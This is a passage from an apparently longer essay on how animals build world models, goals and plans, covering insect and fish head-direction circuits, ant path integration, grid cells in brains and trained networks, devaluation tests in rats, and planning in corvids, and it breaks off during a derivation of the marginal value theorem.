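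Tracking something is only a piece of a world model, because it is different from predicting. A car's odometer tracks how far the car has traveled but doesn't predict where the next turn would lead. To predict the results of actions, a system needs a rule that gives the next state from its present state and a possible action. For the rule to serve as a world model, the system must also be able to apply it to actions it isn't taking, because otherwise it can find out what an action does only by taking it.

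### How a ring of neurons holds a heading

A *ring attractor* is a network of neurons connected in a loop, where each neuron is most active when the animal faces a particular direction. Neurons with similar preferred directions excite each other, and neurons with very different ones inhibit each other. Activity therefore gathers into a single bump, whose position on the loop represents the animal's heading.

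Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, analyze a version with eight neurons, whose preferred directions are 45 degrees apart. Suppose the connection between any two neurons has a strength of ¼ times the cosine of the angle between their directions. If the animal faces the first neuron's direction, the activities around the ring, measured relative to the resting rate, are

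1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71.

To get the first neuron's input, multiply each activity by the strength of its connection and add up the results:

¼ × (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 1.

That is the input that keeps the first neuron at 1. The same calculation returns every other neuron's current activity, so the pattern sustains itself without any outside signal. It would sustain itself equally well at any other position on the ring. Two equal bumps on opposite sides would not last, because their effects cancel and every neuron's input falls to zero.

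When the animal turns, the bump has to move. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how this works in the fly, where a second population of neurons carries information about turning. These neurons receive activity from the bump and send it back shifted slightly around the ring, some clockwise and some counterclockwise. During a turn, one group is more active than the other, so it excites the neurons on one side of the bump and the bump moves that way. A faster turn moves it faster, so its position reflects the sum of all the turns so far. Small errors also add up, so the circuit needs landmarks to correct them.

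### The fly's compass

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held flies in place on a ball, surrounded them with a display whose scene rotated as they turned, and imaged neurons in a ring-shaped part of the brain. A single bump of activity moved around the ring with the fly's heading and persisted in darkness. When two landmarks competed, the bump locked onto one and occasionally switched to the other. Kakaria and de Bivort list this behavior among the marks of a ring attractor in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017).

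But these neurons, called E-PG neurons, might only have been copying another circuit's output. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by making the neurons sensitive to light and shining a laser on a part of the ring away from the bump. A new bump grew there, and the old one faded. After they switched off the laser, the new bump settled at a natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to neighboring positions. If the neurons had only been copying, the old heading should have come back.

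When Kim and colleagues shone light on two places on the ring at once, they could always suppress the bump at one by raising the light's power at the other, so the neurons compete directly. The detailed results best matched a network with narrow excitation between neighbors and uniform inhibition across the rest of the ring, so the cosine pattern above is an approximation.

The artificial bump did not significantly change the flies' behavior. A compass need not immediately affect a fly that isn't trying to go anywhere in particular, though the result would be strange if the compass simply steered the fly. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* cites other experiments showing that flies need the compass activity to hold an arbitrary course. The bump represents the direction the fly is facing, not the direction it is trying to go.

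### Fish, mammals and the number of origins

Insects alone provide only one clear origin of an internal compass. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* traces the corresponding neurons in six insect species and finds that their overall shapes are nearly identical, as expected if insects inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* finds that the wiring differs somewhat between the fly and the locust, although both circuits can work as ring attractors.

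The zebrafish is a more distant relative. In *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023) held the heads of 31 larvae still, left their tails free to move, and found a bump of activity in a group of roughly 50 to 100 neurons in the hindbrain. Left swims moved the bump clockwise and right swims moved it counterclockwise, so it kept pointing in the same direction in the outside world. One swim shifted it by about 47 degrees, similar to the angle a free fish turns in one swim. It stayed in place for tens of seconds between swims. Electron microscopy showed that neurons on opposite sides of the ring are positioned to inhibit each other, as a ring attractor requires.

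The circuit worked without visual feedback, so the fish were probably updating it from copies of their own swimming commands. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* reports that later work found visual input can also reach the fish's compass flexibly, much as it does in flies.

Mammals have head direction cells too, in several brain regions. Their combined activity traces out a ring, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has been able to measure the connections between them. The mammalian compass could be a modified version of the fish's, since both involve related structures in the brainstem.

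Flies and fish probably evolved their compasses separately. Their last common ancestor is the same distant one that octopuses and humans share, the circuits are in very different parts of the brain, and the fish's bump is made of inhibitory neurons. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued in 2013 that the insect structure containing the compass shares an origin with the vertebrate basal ganglia, but the fish's compass isn't in the basal ganglia. It is therefore reasonable to count two origins, one in insects and one in vertebrates, though there may have been only one.

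Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues propose a reason evolution would arrive at this design twice. A heading is an angle, so the activity that stores it should return to its starting point after a full turn, and the circuit should treat all directions alike. Many circuits meet both requirements, but the one with cosine activity and cosine connections lets through the least noise. This result is close to a selection theorem about internal structure, though for a very small part of an agent. They checked the predicted connections against those in the locust and the fly, but these insects inherited their compasses from a common ancestor, so they are hardly two separate tests. The zebrafish may be better evidence, since its activity bump is close to a cosine, while the fly's is noticeably narrower.

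### How a desert ant gets home

A desert ant searching for food may wander a long way from its nest and then run home in a nearly straight line. It does this by *path integration*, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. If **v** is the ant's velocity and **x**(0) is the nest, its position at time *T* is

**x**(*T*) = **x**(0) + ∫ **v**(*t*) d*t*, with the integral running from 0 to *T*.

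Suppose the ant walks 12 meters east, 9 north, 4 west and 6 north. It is now 12 − 4 = 8 meters east of the nest and 9 + 6 = 15 meters north of it. The straight route home is √(8² + 15²) = 17 meters, although the ant walked 31 meters. To find that route, the ant needs to remember only two running totals, its distance east and its distance north, rather than all four stretches. Neurons could keep these totals using the same cosine patterns as the compass, because adding two such patterns neuron by neuron gives the pattern for the sum of the vectors they represent.

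The ant judges direction mainly from the sky and distance largely from its steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf glued stilts to the legs of some ants that had just reached a feeder and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts walked about 50% too far, and the ants with shortened legs stopped a little over halfway. The experiment changed the ants' estimate of the distance home and showed that their behavior depended on that estimate.

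If someone carries the ant in the example 20 meters east, it will still run 17 meters in the same compass direction and then look for its nest about 20 meters too far east. The stored position is enough to get the ant home from wherever it has walked, but it contains no information about the ground in between, and the ant can't use it to work out where it has been put down.

According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, a review of animal navigation, most researchers require a *cognitive map* to include at least several places in a single coordinate system, from which the animal can work out a route between any two of them. Migrating birds show how having a map differs from having only a compass. If researchers move young birds off course on their first migration, the birds continue in the original compass direction and miss their destination, while experienced birds change course and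 head for it.

A few stored vectors can produce shortcuts, which are often taken as a sign of a map. Suppose the ant remembers one feeding site 8 meters east and 15 north of the nest, and another 7 west and 7 north. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives a direct route from the first site to the second, 15 meters west and 8 south, which the ant may never have walked. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* counts some collections of vectors as an intermediate case between simple path integration and a map. The boundary is not sharp, since vectors that all start at the nest already share something like a coordinate system.

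### The honeybee dispute

Randolf Menzel and several colleagues believe that honeybees have a cognitive map. They trained bees to fly to a feeder several hundred meters from the hive, caught them as they left the feeder, and released them somewhere else with a radar transponder attached. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* reports that the bees first flew the distance and direction that would have taken them home from the feeder, as a displaced ant would. They then searched for a while before flying straight for several hundred meters, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. They could not see the hive or the feeder from where they started the straight flight.

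Bees might find their way home without a map by memorizing what various places look like and storing with each view the direction home relative to the sun. Menzel's group tested this explanation by anesthetizing bees for six hours, which slowed their internal clocks and so threw off their sun compass. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* reports that the bees first flew off course to the east but got home as well as untreated bees. The skyline at the site was almost flat, and the researchers concluded that the bees had used features on the ground whose positions relative to the hive they had learned.

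In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) had already built an artificial network to show how much a bee could do without such a map. It combines path integration with separate landmark memories, and a motivation network helps determine which memory is active. The system stores the simulated insect's position, but only the path integration part can use it, so nothing combines all the remembered places. The insect still took routes that other researchers had regarded as evidence of a map.

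The clock experiment counts against memories that depend only on the sun, but not against memories tied to field edges, paths or other features on the ground. Supporters also point to bees that flew directly between a feeder they knew and a site they had learned about only from another bee's dance. *Navigation outside of the box* cites these flights as map-like behavior, though vector subtraction could explain some of them too. Both sides expect bees to fly home across familiar country, so tracking more of those flights may not do much to settle the disagreement. Kim and colleagues could overwrite the fly's heading because they knew which neurons held it. To do the same with a bee's map, if there is one, researchers would first have to find the neurons that hold it.

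### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Each *place cell* may fire in one place or several, and together the cells give a good indication of where the animal is.

In 2021 Hannah Payne, Galen Lynch and Dmitriy Aronov found place cells in the hippocampus of the tufted titmouse, a bird that hides food and remembers many hiding places. Spatial firing was weaker and less common in a bird that doesn't hide food. Aronov's laboratory later found that when a chickadee hides a seed, its hippocampus produces a brief pattern of activity specific to that event, which recurs when the bird retrieves the seed. Birds and mammals inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor, so their place cells are not a clear case of convergence, but the difference between bird species suggests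 that a need for spatial memory strengthens spatial firing.

*Grid cells* were discovered in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the whole floor. The cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other. Different modules have different spacings.

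Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that this arrangement makes path integration easy with few cells. In a corridor with 35 positions, place cells that each fire at one position would need to number 35. Two modules can cover the same corridor with 12 cells. One has 5 cells, each firing at every fifth position, and the other has 7, each firing at every seventh, so every position activates a different pair of cells. A step forward moves the activity on by one cell in each module, wherever the animal is. If each cell instead fired at a random set of positions, the brain would have to learn the effect of a step separately for each position.

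There is good evidence that brains use grid cells in this way. Removing a certain receptor from part of the mouse brain disrupts grid cells but leaves other spatial cells intact, and it makes the mice worse at path integration. The connections between grid cells also seem to follow the shifted pattern of the fly's ring.

### Grid cells in trained networks

Researchers can train an artificial network on the same task by giving it an agent's velocity at each step and adjusting its weights until its output matches the agent's true position. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), by Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei, reported that such networks developed units that fired in grids, although the grids were often square. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, reported triangular grids and wrote that they emerged in "a generic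 network trained to path integrate". If a generic network does develop them, evolution and training had converged even on the firing patterns of single units.

The claim soon proved to lack a good null model, the same problem that had undermined the genome-wide search for echolocation genes. Ben Sorscher and colleagues found that the triangular patterns in Banino's network were no more regular than smoothed random noise. They still thought the general idea was right. Their paper *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* argues that networks trained to path integrate do develop triangular grids if their units can't have negative activity.

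Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track an agent in a square arena 2.2 meters wide, varying the architecture, the training method and the form of the output. A network counted as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 centimeters, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a high enough grid score. Nearly 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like units, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). Even 10% may overstate how often such units arise, because the researchers had concentrated on settings close to those that had produced them before.

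The choice of output format mattered most. Networks trained to report coordinates, or distance and angle, did not develop grid cells. Neither did those whose output units each responded to one place with a simple bell-shaped curve. Grid cells appeared when each output unit was active near one place and suppressed in a ring around it.

The reason is mathematical. Let the central excitation have strength *α*₁ and width *σ*₁, and the surrounding inhibition strength *α*₂ and the larger width *σ*₂. A repeating pattern with spatial frequency *k* then grows according to

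*f*(*k*) = *α*₁*σ*₁ exp(−*σ*₁²*k*²/2) − *α*₂*σ*₂ exp(−*σ*₂²*k*²/2).

Without inhibition, *f* is largest at *k* = 0, so activity is uniform and no grid forms. With the right amount of inhibition, the peak moves to a nonzero *k*, and the network tends to form a pattern that repeats every 2π/*k*. So by choosing the output, the researchers had largely chosen the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the width of the output curves set the grid's spacing, and that each network developed only one module, whereas the brain has several. Real place cells have fields of varied sizes, often several per cell, and lack the suppressed ring. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units fields of varied sizes, with several per unit, the networks still tracked position well, but the grids disappeared.

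Sorscher's group replied that their theory had already predicted this sensitivity. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, pointing out that the same outputs can produce grids in networks that receive no velocity signal. Such networks can't be integrating a path, so the grids must come from the outputs. This seems to refute the original claim that path integration alone produces grid cells.

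It leaves open whether path integration together with other realistic demands would do so, and here the newer work is more favorable. Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes for position when neurons are scarce and their activity can't be negative:

| How the code's quality is measured | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear measure, which keeps rewarding separation between places that are already easy to tell apart | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
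| Nonlinear measure, which rewards separating places that are still easily confused | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. So grid cells solve the rather specific problem of tracking position accurately by self-motion with a limited number of neurons. Some other path-integrating networks develop triangular grids when training also pushes distances between activity patterns to match distances in space. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports that simply connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells does not produce both, and proposes a different model that does.

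Even when the networks' grid patterns resemble those in brains, the networks may not use them as brains do. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of standard trained networks in which a different set of units, active in parallel bands across the floor, does the path integration. These networks can keep track of position without their grid units, whereas mice with disrupted grid cells have trouble doing so. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the networks and brains use fundamentally different mechanisms and that the discrepancy is still unexplained.

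The successful networks do share an internal record of position and a rule for updating it. The record is expected, because training rewarded the networks for reporting position. The update rule takes the present position and a movement and gives the next position, which is why Dorrell and Whittington say that path integration always involves some forward modeling. A researcher could feed a trained network the velocities of an imaginary walk and read off where it would end. But the network has no mechanism for generating possible walks or comparing where they lead, and its output would not include what the agent would find there. An ant's path integrator contains the same kind of rule, and it is unclear whether an ant can ever run it on a journey it hasn't made.

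## Goals and planning in rats, jays and ravens

A fly's compass holds only its current heading, but another set of neurons seems to hold the direction it is trying to go. In 2024 Peter Mussells Pires, Gaby Maimon and colleagues activated small groups of these neurons, and the flies turned to walk in directions the experimenters had picked. This meets a minimal definition of a represented goal, since changing the state changed the behavior. But the experiment gives no evidence that the flies expected to find anything in that direction. A goal matters more to the argument about training when it represents an outcome, such as getting food. Psychologists had a test for such goals decades before anyone could identify the neurons involved.

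### The devaluation test

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might press because it expects the food. Or it might press only because pressing has been rewarded in that box before, which requires no representation of the food. The two kinds of rat behave alike as long as they still want the food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested whether rats press a lever to get food or only out of habit. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and got the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused it. For the experimental group this was the pellet they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free one. When the experimenters returned the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. The experimental group pressed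 less than the control group. Both groups had been ill, and their aversions were equally strong in later tests, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

The last stage has to be unrewarded because, if the lever still delivered pellets, a rat could press out of habit, receive a pellet it now disliked, and learn from that to stop. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately in order to press less: that pressing produces this pellet, and that this pellet is bad.

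*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) relates this to two ways of calculating the value of an action. Suppose one press in 20 yields a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1. A goal-directed system multiplies the chance of a pellet by its current value, and gets 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. After the illness the pellet is worth 0, so the press is too. A habit system stores only the average reward from past presses. That average is also 0.05, but it doesn't record what the reward was, so it stays at 0.05 until the rat presses again and gets nothing.

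A rat that passes this test represents a goal and has a small world model, because it predicts what pressing would produce. The test requires predicting only one step ahead.

### From goals to habits

In 1982 Adams reported that the effect depends on the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Long practice had apparently turned a goal-directed action into a habit. An observer could have said that both groups were pressing to get food, but that would have been wrong about the rats with more training.

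The reward schedule also affects whether lever pressing is goal-directed. Perez and Dickinson recount that every early attempt to find goal-directed pressing failed, and that all of them used interval schedules, on which a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of earning a pellet. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules for the chance that a press earned a pellet, and only the ratio-trained rats pressed less after devaluation. Perez and Dickinson suggest that a rat learns what its pressing achieves from the correlation between how fast it presses and how often pellets come. On an interval schedule, faster pressing hardly brings more pellets. On their account, after long training the rat presses so steadily that there is little variation left to learn from, so the goal-directed system weakens and the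 habit remains.

Other laboratories have had mixed results with overtraining. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017), rats were sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16. The evidence for a habit is also ambiguous, because it consists of behavior not changing after the reward is devalued. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation can produce the same result, since someone who still wants the reward a little has a good reason to keep working for it.

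An animal that can plan would still do well to form habits, because planning takes time. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) proposes that an animal deliberates only if

expected improvement in the choice > average reward rate × time spent deliberating.

A rat that earns two pellets a minute forgoes a tenth of a pellet when it deliberates for three seconds. Early in training, the rat's estimates are uncertain, and deliberating may gain it that much. After hundreds of lever presses, deliberating gains it little because the answer is almost always the same as last time.

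### Crickets

Insects pass a related test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews experiments in which thirsty crickets experienced an odor paired with water four times. A day later the experimenters let them drink until they stopped, and the crickets no longer preferred the odor. Crickets that had four pairings a day for three days still sought it out when they weren't thirsty. Twelve pairings in a single day did not have this effect, so the spacing of training matters as well as the amount. Honeybees and fruit flies also respond less to a learned odor once its reward has lost value.

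These insects seem to have a memory of the reward that affects what they do, but the odor came with water regardless of how the cricket behaved, so the experiments don't show that a cricket knows what its own actions produce. It is also unclear whether insects and mammals evolved this kind of memory separately. Their common ancestor probably resembled a flatworm, and living flatworms can learn to associate a signal with a reward. Mizunami thinks they probably do so without representing the reward, which would mean that learning with such a representation evolved later in each lineage, but nobody has tried devaluation on flatworms.

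### Jays that store food

Rats in a lever box deal with outcomes a few seconds away. Scrub jays bury food and return for it days later, so experimenters can test their memory and planning over much longer periods.

In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays store peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. Jays prefer fresh worms to peanuts. Some of the birds had learned that worms were still good after 4 hours but had rotted after 124. These birds searched mostly where they had put worms when they returned after 4 hours, and mostly where they had put peanuts after 124. The experimenters had removed all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds could not have been guided by its smell. Jays that had never found a rotten worm looked for worms after both delays. The birds evidently remembered what they had stored, where, and roughly how long ago. The next year Clayton and Dickinson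 ran an experiment closer to the rat test. They fed jays one of the two foods they had stored just before letting them search, and the birds looked for the other one.

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether jays can plan for the next day, which is a different ability from remembering food. They housed the birds in a cage with three rooms. On alternate mornings the jays woke up in one end room, where they got breakfast, or in the other, where they got nothing. In the evenings they ate powdered nuts, which they couldn't store. After three mornings in each room, the experimenters unexpectedly gave them whole nuts in the evening, along with places to store them in both end rooms. The jays stored about three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, one room always served peanuts and the other dog kibble, and the jays tended to store each food in the room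 that didn't serve it.

The jays had never before been able to store food for these mornings, so earlier rewards for doing so can't explain their choice. But they might have a built-in tendency to store food where they have gone hungry and to spread each kind of food around. This tendency would usually provide a jay with breakfast even if it never thought about the next morning. Critics therefore asked for evidence from tasks unrelated to storing food.

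### Ravens with tools and tokens

Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested ravens on tool use and bartering. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Five hand-raised birds took part, four in each task. In one task they learned that a particular stone would release food from a box, and in the other that they could trade a particular token to a person for food. Later, with neither the box nor the person present, they could take one object from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. In some experiments the tray also held a small piece of food, less attractive than the reward they could get by waiting.

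| Delay before the bird could use the object | Small food item on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| Almost none | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The birds also had to keep the object and use it later. In the first experiment they used the stone in about 11 of 14 trials on average and traded 78% of the tokens they had taken. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan about as well as apes, and not only when storing food. They stress that the birds took the right object in all eight first trials, before any bird had seen what its choice led to. The chance of guessing right all eight times, with four objects to choose from each time, is 1 in 65,536.

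But guessing is the wrong null model, because the birds had already traded the token for food 35 times in training. Lind (2018) asked in *What can associative learning do for planning?* how well a bird would do if it learned from rewards but never imagined the future. In Lind's model, the animal does something in one situation and ends up in another. It then updates two stored values:

Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

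Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*).

Here *v* is the value of that action in the first situation, and *w* is the learned value of being in that situation. The new situation has an inborn value *u*′, which is high for food, and a learned value *w*′. The learning rate *α* is 0.2.

Lind gave the good food an inborn value of 6. If we ignore the small cost of each action, the first trade raises the value of meeting the trader from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second trade raises the token's value to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, because the token leads to the trader. After 35 trades the token is worth about 5.98, nearly as much as the good food, while the small food item is worth only 2. The simulated bird therefore takes the token whenever it sees one, whether it can use it in 15 minutes or 17 hours. It appears to show self-control only because it prefers the more valuable object.

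Lind's 500 simulated birds reproduced the main pattern, including the perfect scores without a delay. A simpler model without *w* failed, so the results rule out the most basic kind of association. Lind describes the ravens as not choosing the small food item over the useful object, but they chose the food in about a quarter of the trials with a 15-minute delay. In that experiment, the simulated birds' scores with the token also fell less than the real birds' did. This poor fit in one condition is only weak evidence that the ravens were planning. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) accepts that its subjects may also have picked the right object simply because training had made it so rewarding.

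New Caledonian crows provide better evidence. In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed crows one of two baited devices, offered them a choice of objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows picked the tool that fitted the device they had seen and ignored a tool that had been useful with other devices. They would not have done this if they had only learned to value tools in general, though they could have learned a separate association for each device.

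The ravens' choices also kept earning them food throughout the experiments. The rat test avoids this, and Lind recommends testing without reward. One way would be to teach a raven that a stone leads to one food and a token to another, feed it one of the foods until it wants no more, and then offer it both objects for use the next day. A bird that chooses only by stored values should choose as it did before.

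### Two forebrains and an octopus

If ravens and apes both plan, the ability could have evolved in both lineages from the same inherited brain circuits, even though their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago, probably did not plan. Birds have clusters of neurons in place of the neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain, and Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts that anatomists once assumed birds could not be very clever without one. But in both groups, signals from the senses pass through three similar stages: one set of neurons receives the signals, another combines them with other information, and a third sends the result to the rest of the brain.

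Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 investigated whether birds and mammals inherited this circuit from a common ancestor. For *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues labeled neurons in chick embryos by the day they formed and compared them with those of mice and geckos. In one major chick circuit the receiving neurons form first, but in mice they form after others. The excitatory neurons, which activate the next stage, also come from a different part of the embryonic brain and mature into different types. The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar function. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, compared gene activity cell by cell. Birds share most types of inhibitory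 neuron with mammals and reptiles, but many of their excitatory types have diverged. The studies aren't fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno, the senior researcher on the first, also co-directed the second, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*.

The case for convergence relies on the assumption that inherited circuits must develop in the same place and order in each group. Zaremba and colleagues found that two parts of the chicken forebrain with different embryonic origins develop similar gene activity, so a neuron's origin doesn't fully determine what it becomes. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) gives more weight to inheritance, describing many forebrain cell populations as deeply conserved across vertebrates despite differences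 in layout.

*Conscious birds* (2025) reports that the cortex-like arrangement in birds is confined to sensory areas, and that the region that works most like a mammal's prefrontal cortex lies outside them. This also makes the arrangement harder to use as evidence about planning. Birds and mammals both inherited the basal ganglia, and the dopamine neurons that help them learn from reward, from a common ancestor. As with opsins and eyes, both lineages started with important parts.

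The octopus is a more independent case. It has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms, and an arm disconnected from the brain can still make a normal reaching movement. But the brain can also direct an arm. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues found that octopuses could learn to guide one arm through a maze toward food that they could see but the arm could not sense. Some octopuses carry coconut shells across the seabed and shelter in them later, which may be planning or, like much insect behavior, an inherited routine. Cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus, learn to eat fewer crabs during the day if shrimp, which they prefer, reliably arrive at night. This could also come from learned values rather than planning. Cephalopods may be a third origin of planning, but the evidence is weaker than for corvids.

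### Why selection would build goals

The economist Arthur Robson gave a theoretical answer in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001). Natural selection can build in how much a meal or an injury usually matters for reproduction, because those effects stay similar for many generations, but it can't build in which bushes have berries this year. An individual can learn the odds and combine them with its inborn values by choosing the action with the highest expected utility, Σ *pᵢuᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the chance of outcome *i* and *uᵢ* its value. If an animal might face any two of 1,000 gambles, each with the same three possible outcomes, it would need 499,500 rules to cover every pair separately, but only three stored values to rank them all.

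Robson's argument explains why animals have inborn values, but not why they would represent goals. Lind's simulated ravens also have inborn values, and they learn the rest from experience without representing any future meal. A stronger reason to represent goals is that needs can change faster than an animal can relearn. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever signaled a disgustingly strong dose of salt, and they learned to turn away from it. When the experimenters then made the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats went straight to the lever before tasting salt in their new condition, although a stored average of past experience would have kept them away.

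The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that this kind of pressure is common. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he argues that animals evolved belief-like states because the outside world is full of misleading signals, often from predators and prey that benefit from deceiving them. An animal's own organs gain nothing by deceiving it about thirst or hunger, so simple drives triggered by reliable internal signals might be enough, without anything like a preference. David Spurrett replied in 2015 that internal signals are less reliable than Sterelny assumes. Even perfect signals would indicate only what the body needs, and an animal with many possible actions must also work out how much each thing in its surroundings is worth to it. Spurrett argues convincingly that animals need to compare values, but Lind's model also compares values.

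In David Papineau's account of means-end reasoning, from the early 2000s, animals can do a great deal with rules of the form "in this condition, with this need, do that", especially if they can learn new ones. But such rules don't let an animal combine separate facts about causes to work out an action that neither it nor its ancestors ever found rewarding. Passing the devaluation test requires a small version of this ability. Papineau suspects that the general ability came late, perhaps with language.

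Some biologists use "agency" much more broadly, for a capacity for goal-directed activity that all organisms have, with or without a nervous system. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) object that this idea has produced no new experiments, and that complex feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection explain the same facts better. The broad usage also wouldn't support the argument from convergence, because if every organism is an agent, agency probably arose once, near the origin of life, and all later cases are homologous.

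In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) defines this way of thinking as modeling something "as making a choice in order to achieve a goal". The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called it a trap, and Daniel Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave no examples of anyone falling into it. Describing Adams's overtrained rats as pursuing food could be an example, because it predicts their behavior very well until the food changes.

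### How widely planning has spread

Devaluation effects are common in mammals and occur in a simpler form in insects. Good evidence of preparing for needs hours or days ahead comes mainly from apes and corvids. Kabadayi and Osvath note that monkeys do not solve the tasks that apes do. This agrees with Kulveit and Hadshar's remark that most animals are only weakly agentic. However, researchers have mostly tested species they already thought were clever, so planning ahead may be more widespread than the evidence suggests.

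If the apparent pattern holds, hundreds of millions of years of strong selection for finding food and avoiding predators left most lineages without long-range planning. Either rules and habits must have worked well enough for them, or planning must have required too many resources. The inequality for deliberation suggests that planning is most useful when situations are new, a better choice makes a large difference, and the animal has time to wait. A corvid that lives for many years, eats almost anything and stores food for winter meets these conditions far more often than a mayfly does.

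The argument from convergence depends on many separate origins. Planning has perhaps two among these animals, or three if cephalopods are included, and the two better-supported origins share a reward system that predates both. These cases support the claim that planning can evolve again in a large-brained vertebrate with a varied life more strongly than the claim that selection for competent behavior generally produces planning.

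## Foraging animals and the record of optimality models

The argument from optimality assumes that strong selection produces near-optimal behavior. Biologists have tested a similar claim for half a century, mostly on animals looking for food. Foraging is well suited to these tests because an animal makes the same kind of choice many times a day and an experimenter can count what it gains.

### How to build an optimality model

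An optimality model calculates the behavior that would maximize a stated measure of success under stated constraints. The *strategy set* is the modeler's list of what the animal could do, such as staying in a bush for one minute, two minutes or longer. The *currency* is the measure of success, often energy gained per minute. The *constraints* are the facts that limit what the animal can do or know. For example, a bird can't search one bush while flying to another, and it may not know how many berries a bush holds until it lands.

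Energy is only a stand-in for reproductive success. In *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, McNamara, Houston and Collins recommend reproductive value as a common currency for comparing actions such as eating, hiding and mating. Reproductive value is roughly an animal's expected contribution to future generations, given its present condition. It is much harder to measure than energy, so most tests have used energy or something equally easy to measure.

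An optimality model predicts how an animal will behave. It doesn't specify how the animal produces that behavior, and a simple rule of thumb may be enough.

### The marginal value theorem

Food often comes in patches, such as bushes or flower heads, that an animal gradually empties. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out when the animal should leave one patch and travel to the next.

Suppose every patch holds an amount *G* of food, and an animal that stays for *t* minutes gets *Gt*/(*t* + *h*) of it. The constant *h* is the time it takes to get half. If the next patch is *T* minutes away, the animal's long-term rate of gain is

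*R*(*t*) = *Gt* / [(*t* + *h*)(*t* + *T*)].

The rate is highest where the derivative of its logarithm is zero:

1/*t* − 1/(*t* + *h*) − 1/(*t* + *T*) = 0.

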